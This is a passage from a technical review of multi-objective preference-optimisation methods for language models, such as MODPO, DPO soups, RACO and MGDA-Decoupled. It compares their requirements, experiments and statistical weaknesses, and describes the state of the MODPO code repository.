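MPO can also set the weights automatically to help the worst-performing objective. Wang and colleagues first subtract a term that depends only on the prompt from each reward, which leaves $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The KL-penalised value of a policy π on objective $k$ then becomes $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_k]$. Maximising the lowest of these values therefore minimises the policy's largest KL divergence from any single-objective model. This is a sensible compromise, although a policy equally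 close to all the models does not necessarily satisfy all the objectives equally. To find the weights, MPO samples prompts and answers from the reference model and updates the weights by exponential factors, much as GroupDRO does, without training any language model.

Generating text from the product is harder than writing down its formula, because language models produce one token at a time. Suppose two models both start an answer with token A or token B with equal probability. After B, they give the same continuation. After A, there are two possible continuations, to which one model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the exact product starts with A in 37.5% of answers, since no continuation of A is likely under both models. Mixing the next-token probabilities at each step would start with A half the time. The same difficulty affects HyperDPO's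 adjustment of β.

Agnihotri and colleagues give an example of another limit on combining finished models. One answer scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, another has the reverse scores, a third scores 0.5 on both, and a fourth scores 0 on both. With equal weights, the third is best. Without a KL penalty, each single-objective model gives only its highest-scoring answer, so no combination of the models can show that the third answer is better than the fourth. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, each model gives the third answer 0.7% of the probability of its highest-scoring answer, and the fourth 0.005%. Mixing then depends on getting these small probabilities right.

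DPO soups approximate MPO with less computation. They average the parameters of the single-objective models, $\theta_w=\sum_k w_k\theta_k$, so generating text requires only one network. The models must share an architecture and normally a starting point. If training moves each model only a short distance, its log-probabilities change almost linearly with its parameters. Averaging the parameters then approximately averages the log-ratios, which gives nearly the same result as MPO.

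Over larger distances the approximation can fail. Agnihotri and colleagues prove this with a two-layer network, three answers and three objectives, each of which rewards one answer. Averaging the first two models halves the relevant parameters in both layers, so the logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities) of the answers they were trained to favour fall to a quarter of their original value instead of half. For objective weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3), no average of the parameters gives the optimal model, but averaging coefficients of 0, 0.41 and 0.59 give exactly the model that would be optimal if β were 1.94 instead of 1. In this example, soups weaken the effect of training and distort the objective weights, but a search over the coefficients would correct the distortion.

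Lou and colleagues saw a similar distortion in practice. They averaged a helpful and a harmless DPO model with equal weights, and the harmless one dominated, possibly because refusals follow simpler patterns. SPO beat the merged model in 79% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41% on harmlessness. They did not try other weights, which might have given a better balance.

Changing the weights of a soup takes no training, but Gupta and colleagues note that the computation needed for merging adds up if every request has its own weights. MPO avoids repeated merging but has to run all the models for each answer.

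### Requirements compared

The table includes three earlier methods for comparison. "Fresh samples" means answers that a model must generate for training, in addition to those in the preference dataset.

| Method | Reward models or other scorers | Fresh samples | Training runs for the language model | Weights adjustable after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One per objective | Yes, throughout | One per weight vector | No |
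| DPO loss weighting | None | No | One per weight vector | No |
| MODPO | One for each objective except the one that supplies the pairs | No | One per weight vector | No |
| MOPO | None, but every pair needs a label on every objective | No | One per set of floors | No |
| SPO | None; earlier rounds supply the rewards | No | One per objective, with later rounds repeated for each new α | No |
| MO-ODPO | One per objective | Yes, throughout | One | Yes, in the prompt |
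| HyperDPO | None | No | One | Yes, as an input; β also adjustable |
| MINT | A judge for all objectives | Yes, once before training | One | No; it has no weights |
| DPO soups | None | No | One per objective | Yes, by averaging again |
| MPO | None | Only to choose max-min weights | One per objective | Yes, but all models must run for each answer |

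## Experiments in which the true rewards are known

Nobody knows the true rewards behind human labels, so researchers have to score a trained model with a substitute, such as another language model. If the score is poor, the substitute may be the cause. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter picks a reward function for each objective, labels pairs of answers with these functions, trains a model on the labels alone, and scores its answers with the original functions. The experimenter can also make the method's assumptions hold, so a method that does badly has a problem in its derivation, code or optimisation.

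### MODPO on relabelled safety data

Zhou and colleagues took this design from the original DPO paper. They used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, whose creators had also released two models trained on the full dataset, one to score helpfulness and one to score harmfulness. Zhou and colleagues treated the first score as the true helpfulness reward and the negative of the second as the true harmlessness reward, and relabelled the examples with these rewards. They trained on 80% of the examples and used 5%, or about 500, to plot the results. Every run started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, the model that had written the answers in BeaverTails.

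The weight on helpfulness took six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and β was 0.1 or 0.5. The four baselines were MORLHF, DPO soups, DPO loss weighting and best-of-n. Best-of-n samples n answers to each prompt and uses reward models learned from the labels to return the one with the highest weighted reward, without training the language model.

MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness. MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy strategy for reinforcement learning to find. At β = 0.1 the two methods achieved their rewards at similar KL divergences. At β = 0.5 MODPO had a larger lead, but it also moved a little further from the reference model. MODPO consistently beat DPO soups and DPO loss weighting at both values.

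For best-of-n, Zhou and colleagues tried to match MODPO's average KL divergence using the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$. At β = 0.5 this gave n = 64, a divergence of about 3.2. At β = 0.1 the required n was impractically large, so they used n = 128, a divergence of about 3.9. A divergence of 10, for example, would require about 60,000 samples per prompt. Best-of-n therefore had a smaller KL budget than MODPO at β = 0.1. Zhou and colleagues show its results only in the plots and do not state in the text how it ranked.

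### KL divergence, checkpoints and missing points

Three features of this design make MODPO's lead over the simpler DPO methods hard to interpret. The first is that Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO's KL divergence only with that of MORLHF. They left out the other baselines because these either optimise a different objective or, like best-of-n, have a constant divergence. But they also warn that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL divergence, and that warning applies to the comparison with loss weighting too. At the same β, MODPO's target log-ratio gap can be several times as large as that of loss weighting, so MODPO may have moved further from the reference model, which may explain some of its lead.

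They also tested the models every 0.1 epochs until convergence. Three epochs of training allow up to 30 checkpoints per run, or 180 per method at each β, and the front consists of the best of these. If 30 checkpoints were equally good and had independent measurement errors, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The real bias is probably smaller, since neighbouring checkpoints are similar and are tested on the same prompts, but it favours methods whose scores fluctuate more during training.

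Finally, the plots leave out all results that are not on any front. This makes them easier to read but hides how often each method produced a poor model. Someone who picks one weight and trains to the end needs to know how good a typical run is, which can't be judged from the best of 180 checkpoints.

Only the four intermediate weights can distinguish MODPO from the two simpler DPO methods, since all three share endpoints at weights of 0 and 1. Any difference at those endpoints comes from chance or implementation.

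### Why loss weighting did worse

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that loss weighting performs poorly because it has to learn from two noisy datasets at once. Their ablations do not test this, because they only compare versions of MODPO with each other.

It is also unclear how noisy the labels were, because Zhou and colleagues say only that they relabelled the data with the reward models. The labels contained no random noise if the answer with the higher reward always won, but plenty if the winners were drawn with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Another possible explanation is that scoring by average reward favours MODPO's target.

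The experiment closest to testing the conjecture varies conflict instead of noise. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew equal-sized training sets from BeaverTails in which the objectives disagreed on 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs. (The figure for the whole dataset is about 54%.) They trained MODPO and DPO soups on human labels and scored the results with the released BeaverTails reward models. The fronts of both methods fell as conflict increased, and at 90% DPO soups did little better than the model before preference training.

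DPO soups trains a separate model on each objective, so learning two objectives at once cannot explain its decline. Some decline is expected with any algorithm, because training on one objective also helps the other when the labels agree. The sets with fewer conflicts also gave a narrower range of trade-offs. Li and colleagues did not include loss weighting in this test. In their main comparison, which used the same scorers for BeaverTails, MODPO generally outperformed both DPO soups and loss weighting.

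The methods ranked in the opposite order on a different task. In *COS-DPO*, a later version of the HyperDPO paper, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer networks to rank web search results on five objectives. Each result has a recorded label for every objective, so they could check the rankings directly. They compared the methods by hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, using eleven points per method.

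| Method | Hypervolume (× 10⁻³) | Average score on the original ranking task |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 1.263 | 0.360 |
| DPO soups | 1.468 | 0.382 |
| DPO loss weighting | 1.648 | 0.355 |
| COS-DPO | 2.039 | 0.432 |

Loss weighting had a hypervolume 30% larger than MODPO's and did about as well on the original task. Eleven points cover a five-dimensional front very thinly, so their exact positions may have affected the result. Small ranking networks are also a poor guide to language models. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that MODPO beats loss weighting in general.

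### A toy problem with a known optimum

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested MGDA-Decoupled on the two-variable problem described earlier, which has a steep valley along the unit circle. The problem has no preference labels, and they chose its two losses themselves. MGDA-Decoupled solved it in 265 steps. Standard MGDA stalled, and the other methods took 319 to 1,201 steps.

They adapted the problem from a figure in a 2020 paper by Yu and colleagues, which they cite as showing that optimisers such as Adam can stall on a sum of losses. So they chose a kind of surface already known to be difficult for fixed weights. They report results from one starting point, (0.8, −0.2), and one learning rate, 0.005. The two losses are nearly equal at the start, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the second has a gradient about eight times as long. GroupDRO's result also depends on how fast its weights change, and here η was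 0.01, a tenth of the value in their language model experiments.

The toy problem also suits the new method in how the weights change during training. The starting losses are so close that MGDA and MGDA-Decoupled begin almost identically, each with a coefficient of about 0.91 on the first loss. Near the circle, MGDA gives nearly all the weight to the second loss, whereas MGDA-Decoupled gives most of it to the first. This is because MGDA-Decoupled divides the second loss's gradient by the loss itself, and the loss shrinks faster than the gradient, so the ratio grows and the weight shifts to the first loss.

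This works only because the second loss falls exactly to zero. Adding 0.5 to that loss would leave its gradient unchanged, but MGDA-Decoupled could then stop at any point on the circle, as MGDA can. The toy problem therefore leaves out the case that matters most in practice, because DPO losses on noisy labels never fall to zero.

### MOPO's synthetic example

Agnihotri and colleagues designed a synthetic example to show why merging labels is not enough. Both the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two sets of reward functions:

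- Set A: $r_1=e^x+\sqrt y-y$ and $r_2=-\sin x-y^2$
- Set B: $r_1=(x+y)^2$ and $r_2=\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$

The experiments used four datasets built from randomly drawn prompts and pairs of answers. Two datasets have labels from a single reward each, a third keeps only the pairs on which those labels agree, and the fourth has labels based on a weighted sum of the rewards. DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front on all four. A constrained solution, which picks the answer with the highest $r_1$ among those that meet a minimum on $r_2$, came close to the front.

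The comparison is uneven, however, because the constrained solution comes directly from the true reward functions, without labels or training, and its answers are almost by definition on the front. For Set A, a weighted sum with the same information would do just as well. For any prompt, $r_1$ is highest at $y=0.25$ and $r_2$ at $y=0$, so the front consists of the answers between 0 and 0.25. As the weight on $r_1$ rises from 0 to 1, the answer with the highest weighted sum moves from 0 to 0.25, passing through about 0.15 at equal weights, so a range of weights covers the whole front. One dataset with one weight covers only one trade-off, as does a constrained solution with one minimum.

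Set B is a better example of the problem. A higher $y$ always improves $r_1$ and worsens $r_2$, so every answer is Pareto optimal for a given prompt. But both rewards are convex in $y$, so a weighted sum is always highest at $y=0$ or $y=1$. No choice of weights gives a compromise, but setting a minimum on $r_2$ can. If only average rewards matter, though, a suitable random choice between 0 and 1 is better on both rewards than the compromise. At $x=0$, the answer 0.5 scores (0.25, −0.41), while choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability averages (0.5, −0.35).

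The paper also gives two different formulas for the labels. The main text gives the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but the appendix omits the exponentials and divides one reward by the sum of the two. In Set A, $r_2$ is never positive, so the formula in the appendix would favour the worse answer. For example, rewards of −1 and −0.5 would give the first answer a 67% chance of winning. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the example needs to know which formula the code uses.

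MOPO's own results are more informative than the constrained solution because MOPO learns from preference labels. It also approached the front in this example, though a stronger KL penalty kept it further away. In a smaller test with three possible answers, one dataset had a clear winner on both objectives, and MOPO converged to it. In another, the first and third answers each beat the other on one objective, and both beat the second on both objectives. MOPO gave the first and third equal probability. Any mixture of these two is Pareto optimal, so the result shows that MOPO avoids a dominated answer, but not that it finds a particular trade-off.

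### Synthetic and human labels

Tests with known rewards can show whether a loss behaves as derived, at least for a particular network and optimiser, but not how it will behave with real, noisy labels. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, while BeaverTails annotators agreed with one another on only about 60% of pairs. Human disagreement also may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, since people may interpret an objective differently or make more mistakes on some topics than on others. A reward that one neural network computes from text may also be easier for another network to learn than human judgement is.

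The original MODPO paper's evidence that MODPO beats DPO soups and loss weighting comes entirely from synthetic labels, which limits what we can conclude from it about these simpler methods. Zhou and colleagues also trained on human labels, but they did not include either method in those experiments.

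## Experiments on human preference data

Several teams have trained their methods on real preference datasets, although in one of them, UltraFeedback, the scores come from GPT-4 rather than people. Evaluation was also mostly automatic. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluators as a limitation of their MODPO paper, and the RACO, MGDA-Decoupled, MO-ODPO and MINT papers also relied on reward models or language-model judges.

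The teams also chose different rivals, and on human labels the only other training method that Zhou and colleagues ran was MORLHF.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

For the safety task, Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO and MORLHF on the original human labels of their 10,000 BeaverTails examples, with β = 0.1. They compared each model's answers with those of the starting model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and the older GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating how well an answer serves a harmful request violated GPT-4's content policy. They prompted the judges to ignore the order of the two answers, which is a weaker safeguard than judging every pair in both orders.

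MODPO had the better front of win rates, and the results resembled those from the synthetic labels. Zhou and colleagues present these win rates only as a plot. They also show how answers change with the weights. When asked for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model with all the weight on helpfulness named the US Secretary of State and gave an address. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness, the model gave the Sacramento office address of California's Secretary of State, and with 0.1 it declined.

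In the second task, a model answers questions using Wikipedia passages. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains human preferences between answers, and its annotators also marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. Its creators released a reward model for each kind of error. The relevance and factuality models score each part of a sentence +1 or −1, while the completeness model gives the whole answer one continuous score.

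Zhou and colleagues combined each of these rewards with overall human preference. MODPO took its pairs from the human preferences and its margin from the released reward model, with β = 0.5 and weights on preference of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It beat MORLHF at similar KL divergences in all three cases, though by less on completeness. They suggest that the jumps between +1 and −1 made reinforcement learning noisier. This fits the smaller gap on completeness but does not explain why a gap remained.

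The researchers scored the answers with the same reward models they had used in training. This should have favoured MORLHF, which maximises both scores directly, whereas MODPO never uses the reward model for overall preference. MODPO's lead is therefore good evidence that it optimises well, but weaker evidence that its answers are better. When overall preference had a low weight, some models learned to copy passages from the context, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors and omissions.

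Best-of-n with 12 samples per question scored far higher than either method. Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it selects answers with the same models that score them. Its KL divergence is only about 1.6 by the formula they used in the synthetic tests, so the result still shows that much higher scores were possible under these reward models at a modest distance from the reference model.

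MODPO also dominated MORLHF in two tests with three objectives. The first combined relevance, factuality and completeness. None of these has preference pairs, so Zhou and colleagues used their method of random labels. In the second test, they replaced completeness with overall preference, because copying the passages improves both factuality and completeness, and keeping both would have left only two distinct objectives.

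The difference in computation is clearer. On question answering, training one model took 9.4 ± 0.2 GPU hours with MODPO and 34.0 ± 0.5 with MORLHF, about the same ratio as on the safety task (4.0 against 13.8). At the safety task's rates, training six models for a front would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF, not counting the reward models. MODPO is faster because it doesn't generate answers during training. Neither does DPO loss weighting, so it should take about as little time.

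Gupta and colleagues also tested MO-ODPO mainly against methods based on reinforcement learning. They trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR, with four rivals whose trade-offs a user can change after training:

- Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of models that reinforcement learning has trained on one objective each.
- ODPO Soups does the same with models from online DPO, which trains on fresh samples.
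- P-MORL puts the weights in the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, but uses reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on selected samples.

All methods used similar amounts of training compute. Gupta and colleagues evaluated the models at eleven weight vectors, using the same reward models as in training. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of all other methods except ODPO Soups. ODPO Soups reached the highest reward on each individual objective but offered worse trade-offs between objectives.

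A model can learn to exploit the reward models it trains on, so Gupta and colleagues also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare 1,000 answers from MO-ODPO with answers from each of the other methods. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. To win, a method had to be better on one objective and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the other methods', with the smallest lead over P-MORL. A lead of 3 points could be chance. If the two methods together won 60% of the comparisons and the rest were draws, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 5 points either way.

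### RACO and loss weighting on summaries

Chen and colleagues compared their own method, RACO, with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO on human labels. RACO corrects the weighted gradient when objectives conflict. They did not run MODPO because they considered AMoPO the strongest offline method of that type. Any comparison between RACO and MODPO therefore depends on the AMoPO paper's comparison with MODPO, in which the scale of MODPO's margin is hard to interpret.

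For summaries, they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on quality and brevity, with five weights on quality between 0.2 and 0.8. They did not score newly written summaries on these objectives. Instead, they measured how confidently the models ranked 2,000 held-out pairs, using for each objective the average

$$m=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

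RACO had the outermost front for both language models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved its brevity score.

The formula shows where such a lead can come from. On the 60% of pairs where the two objectives have opposite winners, the two scores always add up to 1, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. On the other 40% the two scores are identical. Let $C$ be the average quality score on the conflicting pairs and $A$ the average score on the rest. If the held-out pairs have the same mix, then

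$$m_{\text{quality}}=0.6\,C+0.4\,A,\qquad m_{\text{brevity}}=0.6\,(1-C)+0.4\,A.$$

Changing $C$ moves a model along the front, and only a higher $A$ moves it outwards. RACO's better front therefore means that its models were more confident on pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one, so there was no conflict to resolve. RACO's handling of conflict may still explain the improvement, if conflicting pairs had been hindering learning on the pairs without conflict. But a higher learning rate or a smaller β could also raise $A$, since the score rises with the log-probability gap. Running loss weighting with several learning rates and values of β would help to separate these explanations.

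The measure may also put AMoPO at a disadvantage, because it sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a summary, as DPO does, whereas AMoPO trains on the average per token.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same two models on quality and faithfulness, had them summarise 2,000 Reddit posts, and scored the summaries with one small judge model per objective. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. In a separate test on quality and brevity, removing the clipping step also made the most difference at these extremes.

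### RACO and loss weighting on safety

In the safety experiments, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails. They used an instruction-tuned version and a base version of each, and first fine-tuned the base versions on BeaverTails answers. Measured by the reward models released with BeaverTails, RACO achieved better trade-offs than both comparison methods on all four models.

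GPT-5.1, which compared the answers directly, gave a more mixed result. Chen and colleagues report 24 win rates for RACO, covering four language models, three weights on helpfulness and two rivals. Six are below 50%:

- On the instruction-tuned Gemma, RACO lost narrowly to both rivals, with win rates of 47.6% and 45.8% at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, and 48.8% and 47.0% at 0.5.
- On the base version of Qwen, it lost to one rival at the same two weights, with 43.4% and 49.4%, but beat the other with 57.8% and 64.5%.

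At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO beat both competing methods on every model, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. On the instruction-tuned Qwen, it won at every weight, with win rates as high as 78.9%.

Chen and colleagues do not state the number of test prompts, but all the reported win rates fit 83 prompts if a tie counts as half a win, or 166 prompts without ties. For example, 63.86% is 53 out of 83, and 78.92% is 65.5 out of 83. With 83 prompts, the 95% interval around a win rate of 50% is about 11 percentage points either way. About a third of the 24 rates fall outside that range, all in RACO's favour. The six losses all fall within it, so in those cases RACO could be as good as its rivals, or slightly better or worse.

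The reward-model scores and GPT-5.1's judgements differ most on the instruction-tuned Gemma and the base Qwen. On these models, RACO was the only method that consistently balanced the two objectives according to the reward models, yet all six of its losses under GPT-5.1 occurred there. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 was instructed to put harmlessness first. At high harmlessness weights, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. This probably explains its lower win rates at a helpfulness weight of 0.2. But a user who puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness has priorities close to those in the judge's instructions, and might also prefer the rivals' answers.

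The published examples raise a similar problem. Two of them use a helpfulness weight of 0.8, four times the weight of harmlessness, so a more cautious answer may only reflect a different point on the Pareto front. In the first, a user writes that he is going to break an annoying acquaintance's bike brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan, the loss-weighting model advised against it but then raised the possibility that the acquaintance was new to bike maintenance, and the RACO model told him not to do it. Few people would prefer the first two answers. In the second, the RACO model declined to list slang terms for adult films, while the other two models listed some.

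Tuning is a further reason for caution. Chen and colleagues tried several values of RACO's correction radius $c$ and chose different ones for different models:

- 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama
- 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma
- 0.8 for the base models

The RACO paper describes no similar search for the other methods, and its experiments otherwise used the default DPO settings of a standard software library. DPO loss weighting is RACO with $c=0$, so RACO had an extra setting to adjust. If the experiments also used the default β for AMoPO, its training signal was probably too weak, because AMoPO uses an average per token, which is much smaller than the sum over tokens used in DPO.

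Chen and colleagues published one sensitivity test, on summaries with Qwen, in which varying $c$ between 0.35 and 0.45 made little difference. The test does not cover the values of 0.7 and 0.8. They also do not say which data they used to choose $c$. If they used the 83 safety prompts, some of RACO's lead could be luck. If three settings were equally good and had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would on average look 4 or 5 points better than it really is.

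### MGDA-Decoupled and equal weights

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested MGDA-Decoupled on UltraFeedback with two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2b (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained on about 49,000 prompts with four objectives and tested on another 15,000. For each test prompt, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the answer in the dataset that had the highest total score. The result is a net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

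The simplest baseline was DPO loss weighting with four equal weights. MGDA-Decoupled led it by the following margins, calculated from the published win and loss rates.

| Criterion | Gemma-2-2b (points) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Honesty | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Truthfulness | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overall quality | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Vári-Kakas and colleagues call this strict dominance and conclude that their method gets closer to the Pareto front. Their method leads in all ten comparisons, but these are not independent results. GPT-4o judged the same model's answers on every criterion, and each method had one trained model per starting point, so two slightly better training runs could have produced all ten leads.

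The significance tests compare each method with the untrained reference model, not with equal weights, so they do not establish whether any method is better than equal weights. On Gemma's overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled improved significantly on the reference, by 2.3 points, while the 1.0-point gain from equal weights was not significant. This does not mean that the difference between the two methods is significant. GroupDRO's 1.5-point gain in the same test was not significant, so MGDA-Decoupled's 1.2-point lead over equal weights probably would not be either. The tests resample prompts, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

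On Qwen, every method significantly improved overall quality over the reference, by 1.8 to 4.7 points. MGDA-Decoupled again gained the most, although normalised MGDA did slightly better on three of the four individual objectives. Summing the four scores before creating the preference pairs gave the smallest gain. Equal weights on separate losses beat it by 2.2 points, about three times MGDA-Decoupled's lead over equal weights. For this model, keeping the objectives separate seems to have mattered more than choosing a sophisticated way to combine them. On Gemma, summed scores and equally weighted losses differed by only 0.2 points.

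Experiments on UltraFeedback may understate how much a gradient method can help. Vári-Kakas and colleagues note that some of the dataset's objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, often agree, and they expect larger gains on objectives that conflict more. They also used a fairly high β of 0.5 because lower values made training unstable, and they suggest that a strong pull towards the reference model makes the gradients more alike. The paper gives two learning rates, $5\times10^{-7}$ in the main text and $1\times10^{-7}$ in the appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment will have to choose between them.

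### MINT and MOPO

MINT, which builds preference pairs by comparing candidates on their lowest score, was tested mainly on emotional-support conversations. Its training data came from 300 conversations, and it was tested on 406 turns from 30 held-out ones. Each turn was scored from 0 to 1 for practical progress and for emotional quality. Compared with a model trained only to imitate human supporters, MINT raised practical progress from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. The average of the lower score on each turn rose from 0.37 to 0.64, which is above the human supporters' average on the same measure.

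In price negotiations, where training started directly from a prompted base model, the average lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657 over 103 turns. This smaller gain fits the paper's main finding that MINT helps most when the starting model is badly imbalanced, but the two experiments also differed in model and training stage.

The same Llama-3.1-8B judge selected the training pairs and scored the final answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting this judge's scoring, which is especially a concern in the comparison with human supporters. The reported p-value for emotional support, about $3\times10^{-43}$, is also too small if it treats the 406 turns as independent, since turns from the same conversation are related. Even so, MINT scored higher on 79% of the turns, which leaves little doubt that its answers tend to score higher with this judge.

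Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO, which sets minimum levels for objectives instead of weights, on language models with seven billion parameters. They report that models trained with MOPO on human preference data achieved higher rewards than the baselines and Pareto-dominated them.

### Which methods have met

The MODPO, RACO, MGDA-Decoupled and MO-ODPO papers use different language models, prompts and scorers, so the improvements they report cannot be added together. None of the four compares MODPO with DPO loss weighting on human labels, although Li and colleagues later did so on BeaverTails. RACO and MGDA-Decoupled both correct conflicting gradients without reward models, but neither paper tests the other's method.

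The table shows the rivals that each of the four teams ran on real preference data.

| Method | MORLHF | DPO loss weighting | MODPO | AMoPO | Merged models | Other rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Yes | No, synthetic labels only | – | No | No, synthetic labels only | Best-of-n, on question answering |
| RACO | No | Yes, at several weights | No | Yes | No | RACO without clipping, on summaries |
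| MGDA-Decoupled | No | Yes, at equal weights only | No | No | No | Summed scores, GroupDRO, normalised MGDA |
| MO-ODPO | Only P-MORL, with weights in the prompt | No | No | No | Yes, Rewarded Soups and ODPO Soups | Rewards-in-Context |

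## Attempts to re-run published methods

Each method in that table was tested by its own inventors, who knew their own method best and had the most reason to tune it. An outside team can correct for this by repeating the work, but how to interpret a failed replication depends on what the team repeated.

Re-running a paper's released code on its original data checks whether they produce the published numbers. If the numbers differ, the release may lack a setting or a data split, a software update may have changed the results, or the published run may have scored unusually well by chance. Even if the numbers match, the code may differ from the method described in the paper.

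Re-implementing a method from its paper can reveal differences between the published description and the original code. Matching results suggest that the description is complete and that the outcome did not depend on a quirk of the original code. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the mistake could be in the new program, in the old one, or in a detail that the paper omits.

Testing a published claim with a different language model, dataset or scorer shows how widely it holds. A failure in such a test limits the claim's scope but does not refute the original result.

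### What the MODPO repository covers

There is no known independent replication of MODPO's main result, which is that it produces a Pareto front at least as good as MORLHF's with about a third of the computation. The released code would be enough for only part of a replication.

The repository has scripts for two MODPO experiments. One trains on BeaverTails and, according to Zhou and colleagues, reproduces the paper's safety experiments. The other trains a summariser with a penalty on length, which they describe as a simplified version of their question-answering study. It is much simpler because its margin is calculated exactly from length, without a reward model, whereas the margins in the full study came from learned models of relevance, factuality and completeness. A successful run of the length script would show that the margin code works, but not that MODPO beats MORLHF at answering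 questions.

The README also lists general recipes for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and plain DPO, but none for MORLHF or DPO loss weighting, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to supply code for both methods. Loss weighting takes a few lines of code, but MORLHF needs a full reinforcement learning set-up and, for question answering, a reward model for overall preference. No such model was publicly available, so Zhou and colleagues trained their own.

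The installation instructions specify Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.1.0 for CUDA 11.8, and version 2.3.2 of FlashAttention, a library that speeds up training. The PyTorch command in an early version of the instructions had a single equals sign, which the installer rejects. A later version corrects this and makes FlashAttention optional.

The win rates on human labels cannot be reproduced exactly because helpfulness was judged by text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI shut down in January 2024, before the repository existed. The synthetic safety test is a much better candidate for a re-run because the dataset and the two reward models that label and score the answers are public.

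The README links to training logs on Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. A second team could compare its training curves with the originals to see where they start to diverge. But the logs come from the original authors' runs, so they are not independent evidence.

According to a May 2024 catalogue record on Ecosyste.ms, the repository for Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *MODPO* was created on 10 March 2024 and last changed on 16 April 2024. The README now cites page numbers from the ACL proceedings of August 2024, so at least one edit came later, but the date of the last change is unclear. An undated copy of the repository's front page shows 11 commits and no numbered releases. Nothing on that page identifies the version used for the paper's results, so anyone who re-runs the code should record which commit they used.

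Ecosyste.ms also listed 22 stars, no forks and no open issues for the repository. The repository was ten weeks old at the time, and the figures exclude closed issues and any later activity, so they are not evidence that other people got the code to work. No reproduction report from the issue tracker is known.

Several teams have since used MODPO as a baseline. The BeaverTails experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a replication, and in it MODPO again generally beat DPO soups and loss weighting. Agnihotri and colleagues built their MOPO code partly on the MODPO repository, which does not count as replication. Projects that share code can share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent programs.

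Student re-implementations of MODPO are weak evidence for or against the method. A course project typically uses a small model, with little time for tuning and one run per setting, so a failure could easily come from the project itself and a success could be chance.

### The loss in the paper and in the code

In a Chinese-language article, *ACL 2024*, Jie Liu, who co-wrote the MODPO paper, printed the repository's two loss functions. The MODPO function computes the paper's formula in a slightly different order, subtracting the margin rewards from each answer's score before comparing the two answers. For the pair in the earlier worked example, with equal weights, the code gives the correct value, $2\times(0.3-0.5)=-0.4$. It also doesn't contain the error in *AMoPO*, which multiplies the margin by β in the loss it prints for its MODPO baseline.

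A user could still get the order of the weights wrong. In the paper's experiments section, the first entry of the weight vector is for the objective that supplies the margin, but in the code it is for the objective that supplies the preference pairs. Someone who copies the paper's vector (0.8, 0.2) into the code would swap the two priorities. The mistake would be hard to see on a plot for the safety task, where the weights run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, because swapping them produces the same intermediate models with their labels reversed.

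The MODPO function also returns different values for logging than plain DPO does. The DPO function returns β times the log-ratio, whereas the MODPO function removes the margin and returns an estimate of the reward on objective $k$. With the same language model and the pair above, DPO would record a lead of 0.3 for the chosen answer and count the pair as correctly classified, while MODPO would record a deficit of 0.4 and count it as wrong. Reward curves from the two trainers are therefore not directly comparable.

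Liu's article suggests taking margin scores from a published reward model, people's ratings of individual answers, or the log-ratio between two language models. The loss function accepts any margin scores and does not rescale them, so ratings from 1 to 5 would need rescaling first.

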